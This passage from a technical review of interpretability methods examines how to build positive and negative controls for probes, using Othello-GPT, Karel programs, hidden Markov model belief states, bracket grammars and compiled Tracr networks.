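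A linear test for "black" and "white" would therefore have returned a false negative on a network that tracks the board almost perfectly. The test's sensitivity depends on how the experimenter codes the concept, and Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. An experimenter can try several codings, but must then repeat the same search on every null model, just as when searching over layers. A nonlinear probe depends less on the choice of coding, but it does more of the calculation itself.

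Their baseline, a linear probe on a network with random weights, was right on only 34–37% of squares, while Li and colleagues' probes on such a network were right on more than 71%. Always answering "empty" would score about 53%, so their probe was probably poorly fitted, and the low baseline exaggerates the contrast with the trained network.

Even this network is not an equally good positive control on all inputs. The probe's accuracy falls towards the end of a game, and from about the 30th move the network often settles on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. When few squares remain empty, simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves. Edits to the board representation still work in this phase, with 0.112 errors against 1.988 without them, so the network still uses it. But the same test on the same network would show lower sensitivity on late positions than on mid-game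 ones.

### More models and more rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. When trained on the full set of random games, each made fewer than 0.1% illegal predictions. They did much worse with less data. GPT-2, trained from scratch, got 49.2% of its predictions wrong after 2,000 games, 26.8% after 20,000, 13.6% after 200,000 and 10.4% after 2 million. A series like this could serve as a graded control, since it includes networks ranging from those that have barely learned the rules to those that have mastered them.

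Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes because they can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a network arranges the board as a whole. They instead looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and found that the models' board features were highly similar once mapped. They also reported up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, where a model trained only on moves identifies the right positions on a board. They regard these results as stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models represent the board. Comparing models avoids the labelling problem, but two networks that receive the same moves and predict the same next moves could have similar activations for reasons unrelated to the board.

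Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) show in *MetaOthello* that high similarity also needs its own baseline. They trained networks on mixtures of Othello and altered versions of it, then compared the probe directions for the two games. One version keeps the rules but scrambles the names of the squares. The raw similarity between its directions and those of ordinary Othello was about 0.03, no better than chance, but it rose to 0.98 after the best possible rotation. The same procedure raised the similarity of random directions to 0.68, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has many free parameters. The evidence that the two games share a board representation is therefore the gap between 0.68 and 0.98.

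In another version, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured row. Many move sequences are legal under both sets of rules but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found that directions from a probe for one game could edit the other game's board nearly as well as that game's own directions. A network trained only on the altered game could also serve as a negative control, which ordinary Othello alone can't supply. It receives the same kind of moves but doesn't need to track the ordinary board, so a test for the ordinary board should fail on the squares where the two boards differ.

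### Changing the meaning of the commands

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) replaced the board game with Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. This version has five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each training text showed five starting grids, the five grids the program turned them into, and then the program. The grids in between never appeared in the texts, so they are the planted variable.

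After training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks. The researchers ran each unfinished program as the network wrote it, and trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. Averaged over these three features, accuracy was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for the most complex one. In the second half of training, probe accuracy and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

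High probe accuracy early in training would have meant little. At one point the network answered every task with the same program, which repeated the command to pick up a marker nine times. The robot never moves in that program, so a probe has almost nothing to predict.

As with Othello, the probe might have worked out the robot's position itself from activations that held only the starting grid and the list of commands. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the network and its activations the same but changed the meanings of the commands, so that "turn right" might make the robot step forward. They calculated the states each program would produce under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict them. If the activations held only a record of the text, probes should be about equally accurate under either set of meanings. The new probes were less accurate, which suggests that the activations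 already reflect the original meanings.

This negative control keeps the same network but replaces the concept. Both the original and the replacement states follow from the input, so the activations contain the information needed for either, and the comparison isolates how easily each can be decoded. A random-weight baseline isolates this less cleanly because it removes all the effects of training.

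### Latent causal probing

The argument works only if the altered language is no harder than the original. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) formalizes this requirement. It describes the simulator as a structural causal model, which specifies the variables in a process and how each depends on others. *M* is the true world and *M′* is the altered one. *a*(*X*, *Y*) is the accuracy of a probe trained and scored on the hidden states of world *Y*, when the network was trained on text from world *X*.

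The quantity of interest is how much accuracy would disappear if the network had learned from the other world:

*a*(*M*, *M*) − *a*(*M′*, *M*).

Measuring it directly requires training a second network. Changing only the probe's labels gives a cheaper difference:

*a*(*M*, *M*) − *a*(*M*, *M′*).

They call *M′* a valid baseline if it meets two conditions:

*a*(*M′*, *M′*) ≥ *a*(*M*, *M*) and *a*(*M*, *M′*) ≥ *a*(*M′*, *M*).

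Under the second condition, the easier-to-compute difference can't exceed the quantity of interest. If that difference is positive, part of the probe's accuracy must come from what the network learned. The first condition ensures that the same conclusion holds when the two worlds are swapped.

These conditions exposed faults in the 2023 experiment. One of its altered languages redefined the marker commands as turns, so the robot turned more often and its path became harder to predict, which could have caused the drop in accuracy. The network had also written the test programs itself while the final grid was in its input, which leaked information about the true meanings. For the new experiment, Jin and Rinard used random programs, replaced the final grid with a copy of the first, and exchanged meanings only among "move", "turn left" and "turn right".

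Their main altered language rotates the three meanings in a cycle, and they argue that symmetry makes it a valid baseline. The symmetry is exact when two commands swap meanings, because renaming the commands then turns each world into the other, but it is inexact for a cycle of three, where renaming gives the reverse cycle. Swapping just "move" and "turn left" produced nearly identical results, so the conclusion does not depend on the cycle.

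Raw accuracy was a poor guide. The most complex probe scored about 51% on states at steps that the training texts had shown as final grids, and about 15 points remained after subtracting the baseline. It scored about 58% on states at other steps, but only about 7 points remained.

Swapping "turn left" and "turn right" gave a difference of about zero. The swap usually mirrors the robot's path, so a probe can learn the mirrored path as easily as the original. Jin and Rinard argue that a null result from one valid baseline is no reason to reject the hypothesis, and that one positive result is enough to accept it. This is reasonable for a single baseline chosen in advance, but trying many altered worlds and keeping the largest difference raises the false-positive rate, as searching many layers does.

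The method also needs a world whose rules can be changed in ways that have a clear effect on the texts. It is easy to describe what Karel texts would look like if "turn right" meant "move", but not what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

### When the network does not learn the planted variable

Good predictions, such as those of Othello-GPT and the Karel network, do not prove that a network has learned the simulator's state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple counterexample based on a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that has no information about the board and picks a column at random will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

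They therefore tested longer continuations. For compression, a network should allow the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state. For distinction, when two histories lead to different states, the network should allow continuations that are possible after only one of them after that history and not the other. They applied both tests to Othello-GPT and to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, where the hidden state is the current intersection and the destination. The table's legal-move and probe figures for Othello come from Li and colleagues, and the probe figures are for the nonlinear probe at its best layer. All scores run from 0 to 1.

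| Training data | Legal next step | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: none (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi: shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Taxi: shortest routes with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Taxi: random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello: championship games | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
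| Othello: random games | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Three of these networks have probe accuracies of 0.91 or 0.92 and almost no compression. Their failures also appear when they generate routes. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the steps with random legal turns, the share of valid journeys from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. With the same detours, almost all of the random-walk network's journeys remained valid.

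The compression test is strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories, and a single mismatch set the score to zero. A move also counted as allowed only if the network gave it a probability above 1%. A network trained on championship games predicts what strong players do, so it may give a legal but weak move a probability below 1%. Its score of 0.00 therefore doesn't prove that it lacks an internal representation of the board. The detour test gives stronger evidence against a coherent board, because only 5% of the network's games remained valid when 10% of moves were replaced by random legal ones. This network is a reasonable positive control for decodability, but a poor one for the claim that its predictions depend on a coherent board.

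Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, planted a rule rather than a state. Their simplest world has 1,024 numbered states and two actions, left and right, that undo each other. If going left from state 1 leads to state 2, going right from state 2 leads back to state 1. They trained transformers on 95% of the transitions and chose the other 5% so that each could be inferred from the rule and the training data.

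Under ordinary next-state training, the network receives every state along a path and predicts the next. It learned all the training transitions but got only 0.4% of the held-out ones right, no better than chance. A larger network in a world of 8,192 states got 0.1%. In what the paper calls compositional training, the same network trains on the same paths with the intermediate states hidden from its input, so it has to combine actions internally. It got 97.0% right. Fine-tuned language models showed a similar contrast on the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. They answered about 1% of held-out facts correctly after training on sentences that named the intermediate person, and 73% after training on sentences that omitted the name.

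Compositional training didn't always work. Networks trained with either method failed to learn that repeating an action a fixed number of times returns to the start. Results also depended on how many examples of a rule the training data contained. In a world where one action equals two others in succession, accuracy on held-out transitions was 2% with 31 examples, 62% with 512 and 93% with 922. The network in the left–right world had learned all its training transitions after 1,200 steps but took about 16,000 to get half the held-out ones right, so stopping when training accuracy reached 100% would have produced a network that hadn't learned the rule.

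The two training methods provide an imperfect pair of controls. The networks have the same architecture and use the same paths, but they differ in more than the rule. The compositional network has to work out the intermediate state itself, whereas the other network receives it as input. A test could therefore distinguish the networks by detecting that calculation, even if it cannot detect the rule. Detkov and Thomson based their conclusions on the networks' answers, so how the rule appears in the activations remains an open question.

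A network may also fail to learn a variable because learning it brings little benefit. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) built simulated worlds with known coordinates and tested which coordinates a trained network's internal state contained. One coordinate stays fixed throughout a sequence and sets how strongly each frame depends on the one before. No single frame reveals it, but a simple regression on products of successive frames recovers it well (R² = 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average). Probes on the trained networks scored about zero, the same as with shuffled labels. The probes were working, since they recovered a different known quantity from the same activations with R² between 0.85 and 1.0.

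Vakalis calculated that even a perfect estimate of this number would have reduced the network's training loss by only about 0.3%. When the network also had to predict the number directly, a probe recovered it with R² = 0.78 in one run. In a second run, the network memorised the training sequences instead, and it learned the number properly only after Vakalis gave the extra task ten times as much weight. This evidence is exploratory and comes from one environment, but it shows that the architecture could represent the number and that ordinary training had not produced that representation.

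Whether a probe can read a variable also depends partly on chance. In another experiment, Vakalis trained 20 networks with the same architecture, data and schedule, at a setting where a variable was only just becoming readable. The variable crossed the study's threshold in nine of the networks (45%, with an exact 95% interval of 23% to 68%).

Such failures distort the measured sensitivity. Suppose a share *q* of the supposed positive controls learned the variable, and the test has sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*. The expected share of "yes" verdicts is

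*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

With *q* = 0.45, *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05, the apparent detection rate is about 0.43. A good test would appear to miss more than half of its targets, and someone might discard it because of a fault in the controls.

### Checks before a network counts as a positive control

An experimenter can make the first two checks before training any network. One is whether the data determine the planted variable. Jin and Rinard describe a world in which "put down a marker" sends the robot to a random place, and "turn right" brings it back, puts down the marker and then turns the robot. If a program gives those two commands in succession, its first and last grids are the same as in the real Karel world, and only the hidden grid between them differs. A network trained only on such programs could learn either world, so a probe for the intended one might fail. Training on more varied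 programs rules out the alternative world.

The other check is how much the variable helps with prediction, which the experimenter can measure by comparing the best possible loss with and without access to it, as Vakalis did. For some simulators, including the hidden Markov models of the next section, the experimenter can calculate this difference exactly. If the gain is a fraction of a percent, the experimenter should change the data or the training task so that the variable matters more.

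After training, the network has to pass a behavioural test that it could not pass without the variable. High accuracy on the training data or a high rate of legal next steps is not enough. Better tests use held-out transitions, detours, or different histories that lead to the same state. It also helps to measure how close the network comes to the best achievable predictions. Chawla and colleagues report this on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect match with the true probabilities, and all their networks scored above 0.98. The experimenter should run these tests on every seed, since identical training can produce different results.

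The evidence that a network has the variable must not come from the concept test under study. If the experimenter keeps only the networks on which a linear probe succeeds and then measures the sensitivity of linear probes, the result will be close to 1 even if the probe is poor. Behavioural tests avoid this circularity, but they tend to select networks that learned the variable thoroughly, so the measured sensitivity may be too high for weaker cases. To support claims that a network uses the variable, the experimenter also needs an intervention, such as the edits to Othello-GPT, that differs from any the concept test relies on.

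A network that fails these checks may still carry information about the variable, so it doesn't automatically qualify as a negative control. In one of Vakalis's experiments, a linear probe failed to recover a variable (R² slightly below zero), yet the network predicted measurably better when it had access to the information behind that variable. The network was evidently using some of that information in a form the probe couldn't detect. The safest course is to set the pass mark before running the concept test, exclude failed networks from both the positive and negative controls, and report how many were excluded.

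## Synthetic grammars and hidden Markov models

For some simple simulators, an experimenter can calculate the lowest loss any predictor could reach and the exact probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Comparing a network's loss with this minimum shows how close the network is to the best possible prediction, and the exact probabilities are precise targets for a probe. The experimenter can also create graded controls by changing a few probabilities to make the hidden state easier or harder to infer without changing its dynamics.

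### Updating a belief by hand

A hidden Markov model (HMM) moves at random among a fixed set of hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The next state depends only on the current one, with probabilities given by the transition matrix, *T*. The emission matrix, *E*, gives the probability of each symbol in each state.

Suppose a dealer tosses one of two coins. The fair coin lands heads half the time, and the loaded coin lands heads 90% of the time. After each toss, the dealer secretly swaps coins with probability 0.1. The coin in use is the hidden state, and heads and tails are the symbols. An observer who knows the rules, but not which coin came first, starts with a belief of 0.5 in each coin and predicts heads with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70.

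The first toss lands heads. By Bayes' theorem, the observer's belief becomes

fair: 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.70 = 0.357; loaded: 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.70 = 0.643.

The dealer may then have swapped coins, so the belief about the next toss is

fair: 0.357 × 0.9 + 0.643 × 0.1 = 0.386; loaded: 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.1 = 0.614.

The probability of heads rises to 0.746. The pair (0.386, 0.614) is the belief state. The observer needs to remember only this pair, because two histories that lead to the same belief state give the same predictions for every later toss.

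Loss here is the average of −ln *p*, in nats, where *p* is the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that appeared. No predictor can have a lower expected loss than the observer who updates the belief exactly. In the coin world, always giving heads a probability of 0.70 results in a loss of 0.611 nats, and also using the latest toss lowers it to 0.600. Tracking the coin therefore reduces a network's loss only slightly, but the reduction would be larger if the coins differed more or were swapped less often.

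### Beliefs as points in space

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for belief states inside transformers trained only to predict the next symbol. A belief over three states is three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For an HMM called Mess3, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal in this triangle. The researchers fitted a linear regression from the network's final activation, a list of 64 numbers, to the correct belief, and the regression's outputs reproduced the fractal.

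The match improved gradually during training, and a regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, the belief is a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, so a linear probe can't tell which of the two the network represents. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, in which two random bits are followed by a bit that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network had evidently kept information that mattered only for predicting symbols after the next one. But the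 regression worked only on the activations of all layers joined together, which gave it more coefficients to fit, so the same regression should be run on an untrained network for comparison.

These experiments did not test whether the network uses its beliefs. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the same trained Mess3 network. They moved its activations towards a chosen belief and compared its output with the output implied by that belief. An ordinary least-squares probe decoded the beliefs almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.000095, but steering with it gave an output error of 0.214. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, had a higher decoding error (0.0040), but steering with it gave a much lower output error (0.0020).

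The formula for the probe's weight on each principal direction of the activations explains the difference:

*w* = covariance with the belief / (variance of the activations + *λ*/*n*).

Here *λ* is the strength of the penalty and *n* is the number of inputs. When *λ* is zero, a direction that hardly varies can get a huge weight even if its covariance with the probe's target is tiny. Moving the activations along such directions barely affects the output. An experimenter who relied on the least-squares probe could have concluded that the network ignores its beliefs, which would be a false negative. Emneby and colleagues chose *λ* by its steering results on the same data, so the ridge probe's reported error may be slightly too low, but it is about a hundred times smaller than the least-squares probe's.

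### Three levels of visibility

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) used HMMs as graded controls. A redesigned experiment later replaced the exploratory version from May 2026. The HMMs in the main experiment all had four hidden states, six symbols and the same transition matrix, and differed only in their emission matrices. In the easy condition, three of the states each emitted a characteristic symbol at least 72% of the time, so the symbols nearly identified the state. In the hard condition, no state emitted any symbol more than 25% of the time.

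X trained five small transformers per condition, each from a different seed. All 15 came within 0.02 nats of the best possible loss. X then tested whether their activations contained four distinct states that followed one another as the hidden states do:

1. Collect activations from one group of sequences and sort them into four clusters by similarity.
2. Use the true hidden states to match each cluster with the state it fits best.
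3. Assign each activation from a fresh group of sequences to a cluster, and count how often each cluster follows each other cluster.
4. Compare the resulting transition matrix with the true one.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the possible next states, where *p* is the true probability and *q* the estimate. It is zero for a perfect estimate. A matrix with 0.25 in every cell, which contains no information about the transitions, would average 0.367 over the four rows.

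| Visibility | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

In the easy case, the trained and untrained networks did not differ significantly (p = 0.321), so the result is not strong evidence that training created a copy of the hidden process. The shuffled control alone would have made it look like strong evidence, because shuffling destroys every pattern over time, including those in the visible symbols. An untrained transformer's activations also depend on those symbols. When the symbols nearly reveal the state, clusters of its activations can follow the state without any learning, which probably explains the untrained network's score of 0.120.

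Treating any score better than the shuffled score as evidence of learned structure would therefore give false positives for untrained networks in the easy and medium conditions. Training did have an effect in the medium condition, where the trained networks scored better than the untrained ones in all five seeds, by 0.049 on average (p = 0.0086). This difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three conditions.

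X also trained a ridge probe to recover the exact belief before each symbol. The probe's R² was high on the trained networks, but it did about as well or better on other inputs. The last three columns give the KL divergence between the true belief and the probe's estimate, so lower is better.

| Visibility | R², trained | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
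| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.00040 |

The hidden state changes often, so older symbols soon become weak evidence and the last few nearly determine the belief. A probe can calculate the belief from any activations that preserve those symbols, whether or not the model has been trained. An R² of 0.925 therefore shows that the belief is decodable, but not that training made it decodable.

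### What the interventions add

X next ran interchange interventions between sequences. If the clusters correspond to states that the network uses, a replacement from the same cluster should change the output less than one from a different cluster. In the easy condition, the average change, measured by KL divergence, was 0.009 for same-cluster replacements and 0.236 for different-cluster ones. The corresponding values were 0.007 and 0.080 in the medium condition and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard one. The difference in the hard condition was statistically significant (p = 0.00117) because it had the same sign in all five seeds, but it was about a hundredth of the difference in the easy condition.

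In another intervention, X replaced the activation at one position with a cluster's average and compared the output with the symbol probabilities of the matching state. In the easy condition, the error fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the right cluster and rose to 0.938 with a wrong one. In the medium condition, it fell from 0.385 to 0.188 with the right cluster and rose slightly to 0.394 with a wrong one. In the hard condition, the error fell from 0.0393 to 0.0223 with the right cluster and 0.0228 with a wrong one, so the improvement barely depended on the state's identity.

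The error of 0.323 could arise even if the network used the state well, because the target for this intervention assumes certainty about the coming state, which even a perfect observer would lack. The network has to predict each symbol before seeing it, and no hidden state has more than a 70% chance of leading to any particular next state. Neither intervention rules out that the clusters are based on recent symbols rather than hidden states, since recent symbols would also affect the predictions.

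The clustering procedure was also given the true number of states and the labels needed to match states with clusters, neither of which would be available for an ordinary language model. X intervened at one layer, and all the networks had only two. X added the untrained transition control and a second transition matrix after the main results. With the second matrix, recovery again worsened as visibility fell, but X reported only shuffled and random controls for it, so it is unclear whether training would again help in the medium condition.

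### When 0.02 nats is too loose

The 0.02-nat rule does not ensure that the networks in the hard condition learned to track the hidden state. X's published matrices imply that, in this condition, a predictor that knew the hidden state exactly would gain only about 0.019 nats over one that always predicted from the overall symbol frequencies. A network that had learned only those frequencies would therefore have passed.

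The hard networks were on average 0.0190 nats above the best possible loss, so their predictions provide no evidence that they tracked the state. The clustering test's negative result on them may have been correct. However, a probe recovered the belief from these networks with an R² of 0.777.

In the other conditions, using only the previous symbol improves prediction by at least about 0.04 nats (medium) or 0.08 nats (easy). Those networks must have learned to use the history, although a shortfall of 0.02 nats could still be a large part of the possible gain from using it.

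Belief probes can give a different result when networks are trained for longer. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers and recurrent networks on several HMMs until their loss was within 0.0005 nats of the best possible. Probes recovered the beliefs better from these networks than from an untrained network or from the last eight symbols. The HMMs and networks also differed from X's in other ways, so the tighter fit may not be the only reason for the different result. X's negative result on belief probes comes from networks that stopped training early, so it can't be generalized to all transformers trained on HMMs.

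### Hidden states in ordinary text

The symbols in these experiments look little like language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, instead planted a hidden state in prose by adding one of eight directions to a language model's activations while it wrote. The active direction followed a Markov chain arranged in a ring. At each word or part of a word, it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea could calculate the exact belief about the state by running the writing model under each of the eight states and comparing the probabilities it assigned the text.

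A probe on a 110-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch on this text predicted the belief with R² = 0.49. A probe on a control network, trained on text with the same eight states but with jumps allowed between any two, reached 0.41. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current state in the text, which is useful for predicting either kind of text, and only a small part could come from learning the ring.

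In the first network, the average activations for the eight states formed a ring, but this was partly an artefact. Just after a change, an activation may still partly reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so averaging makes neighbouring states look closer together. Jerpelea removed this effect by using only the text before the first change in each document. The true ring order still fitted best of all 2,520, whereas in the control networks it ranked near the middle. This is evidence of a learned ring, but only in the first network.

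In a related experiment, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six pretrained language models on 40 HMMs. The models received symbols from an HMM as a prompt and had to infer the process from them. Probes for the HMM's beliefs reached peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99, while shuffled beliefs gave very low values. But when the researchers prompted the models with sequences in which each symbol depended on at most the one before it, probes for the full HMM's beliefs still scored surprisingly well for most types of HMM. As in X's experiment, shuffling was a much easier control to beat than one that preserved simple patterns in the symbols.

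### Matched brackets

Formal grammars provide positive controls in which the correct state is certain. The Dyck language consists of sequences of brackets that close in the right order, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". A program can check a sequence with a stack by adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket arrives. The depth is the number of brackets on the stack. The sequence so far determines the stack exactly, so an observer's belief always assigns all its probability to one state.

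The experimenter can adjust the task's difficulty by changing the number of bracket types and the maximum depth. Going from two types and a depth of four to twenty types and a depth of ten raises the number of possible stacks from 31 to about ten trillion.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a transformer can solve the task without stack-like attention. Attention is the set of weights with which a transformer combines information from earlier positions, and a natural test for a stack is whether most of the weight at a closing bracket falls on the most recent unclosed opening bracket. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. For perfect prediction at any length, it is enough, and under mild conditions necessary, that the two brackets of each matched pair cancel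 in the second layer, so that what remains depends only on the unclosed brackets.

Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, even one that gives every earlier position the same weight. Wen and colleagues trained networks with this uniform attention, and the networks fitted the data with over 99% accuracy. A test for stack-like attention alone would miss the solution in these networks.

Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Across 40 initialisations, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns was 2.20 for networks given each bracket's position, 2.27 for networks without it, and 2.85 for random patterns. All the trained networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. With one particular fixed first layer, the difference fell to 0.24, so attention patterns can be consistent when the architecture is more constrained. The ordinary networks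 also did worse on much longer sequences, which suggests that some had not learned a general method for matching brackets. The ordinary networks are therefore good positive controls for bracket matching at the trained lengths, but weaker ones for a complete stack algorithm.

Transformers trained on bracket sequences sometimes develop stack-like attention. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer networks on sequences with at least 20 bracket types. In their standard-size networks, about 98% or more of the second layer's attention at a closing bracket went to the matching opening bracket. On harder versions of the task, blocking that connection reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 1.4.

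A probe could decode the depth from the same networks, but deleting the directions it used had almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the networks did not need those directions to predict brackets. Concluding that the networks did not need the depth itself would require knowing that the deletion had removed the depth information.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked what such deletions remove. Each network learned one of three tasks: report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity), track the order of three objects as they are rearranged (permutations), or report the depth of a bracket sequence. Jiang fitted a probe for the correct answer, deleted its direction from the activations and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe was about as accurate as the old one. For example, accuracy stayed at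 1.000 for a transformer on bracket depth and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on parity.

For example, suppose the activations contain two copies of an answer *y*, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The network fails if later layers use the first copy, but nothing changes if they use the second. In both cases the answer is still in the activations, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

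The networks are positive controls for use because their task was to output the answer that the probes looked for. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by less than 5%, so a test based on that deletion would have missed almost all of these networks. Jiang then repeatedly fitted a probe and deleted its direction until a new probe did no better than chance or 100 directions had been deleted. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, this removed 78% to 98% of the networks' accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%.

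The comparison with random directions matters more for bracket depth. Deleting 32 probe directions reduced the transformer's accuracy above chance by 83%, while deleting 32 random ones reduced it by 4%. Deleting 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions reduced it by 59% even when the directions were random, so a large drop after deleting that many probe directions is much weaker evidence that they encode depth.

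Repeated deletion can still miss some forms of information. In one Mamba network, a linear probe's accuracy on parity fell to chance after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task. The deletions were at the last layer, from which the network calculates its output, so the parity must have survived in a form that linear probes can't detect. Many other runs reached the limit of 100 deletions before the probe fell to chance, and results sometimes varied widely among the four seeds. Jiang recommends fitting a new probe after every deletion before interpreting the deletion's effect. This would detect an incomplete linear deletion but not a surviving nonlinear copy.

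Li, Zheng and colleagues came close to producing a negative control for tests of whether a network uses information. They further trained their HMM networks to make decisions that depended on only part of the hidden state. After the networks were trained on example decisions, probes could still recover the irrelevant part almost as well as before (98% of the original score, for the information that affects the next symbol), but its effect on the decisions fell to 15% of the original. They measured that effect without a probe, by comparing decisions on pairs of sequences that differed only in symbols carrying information about the irrelevant part. An experimenter could use the same comparison to check a deletion test, though a well-powered test might still correctly detect some use because 15% of the effect remained.

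## Variables built in by hand: compiled networks and synthetic activations

An experimenter who trains a network on simulated data has to check whether it learned the planted variable. The experimenter can avoid this check by writing the variable directly into a network's weights, or by generating artificial activations that contain it, without a network. In both cases the experimenter knows exactly where the variable is and what form it takes, but hand-made weights and activations can differ greatly from those that training produces.

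### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. An instruction that changes each item of a sequence separately becomes a feed-forward layer, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes attention.

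The paper's main example is a program that calculates, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It first sets a variable to 1 wherever the letter is "x" and 0 elsewhere, then averages that variable over all positions up to the current one. For the input "xacx", the variable is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network has 14 numbers at each position, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the variable and one holds the output.

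This network can serve as both a positive and a negative control for a probe. Before the attention layer that does the averaging, the activations at a position contain nothing about earlier letters, so a probe for the fraction should do no better than a guess based only on the current letter and its position. After that layer, the probe should be perfect. An untrained transformer is a less clean negative control because its activations also carry information about earlier letters. A probe for the "x" variable, however, should succeed at every layer of the compiled network, even before the network calculates the variable, because the letter is part of the input.

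Compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret. Each variable has its own dimensions, which no other variable uses at any layer, and most of the weights are zero. A crude test that checked one activation dimension at a time would find every variable. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the activations would remove this shortcut. RASP also can't express computations that make some next words more likely than others, which is most of what a language model does.

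They tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that squeezes the activations into fewer dimensions. The "x" network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. But when they compressed a network that sorts numbers, its accuracy stayed almost perfect while its internal states changed. The average cosine similarity between the original and compressed networks' layer outputs was about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The original network had a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the place as a single number. Compiling was meant to remove doubt about how a network represents its variables, but this training brought some back, because a test for the variable's original form could fail on a network that still sorts almost perfectly.

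### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to have more natural weights while keeping the structure fixed. They started from 86 known circuits (sets of components that together carry out a computation) and trained a new transformer to implement each one. Of these circuits, 85 came from Tracr programs and one was a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in the language model GPT-2.

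They built on a method called interchange intervention training, which assigns each variable in the program to a component of the new network. During training, it applies the same interchange intervention to the variable and to its component, and penalises any difference between the two outputs. The method never intervenes on components that have no assigned variable, and these can end up doing part of the computation.

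Suppose the program calculates 3*x* + 2 and the network outputs the sum of three components. The assigned component holds 3*x*, while the other two hold *x* and 2 − *x*. The output is always correct, and replacing the assigned component has exactly the predicted effect. But replacing either of the other two alone changes the output, so the network doesn't have the intended structure.

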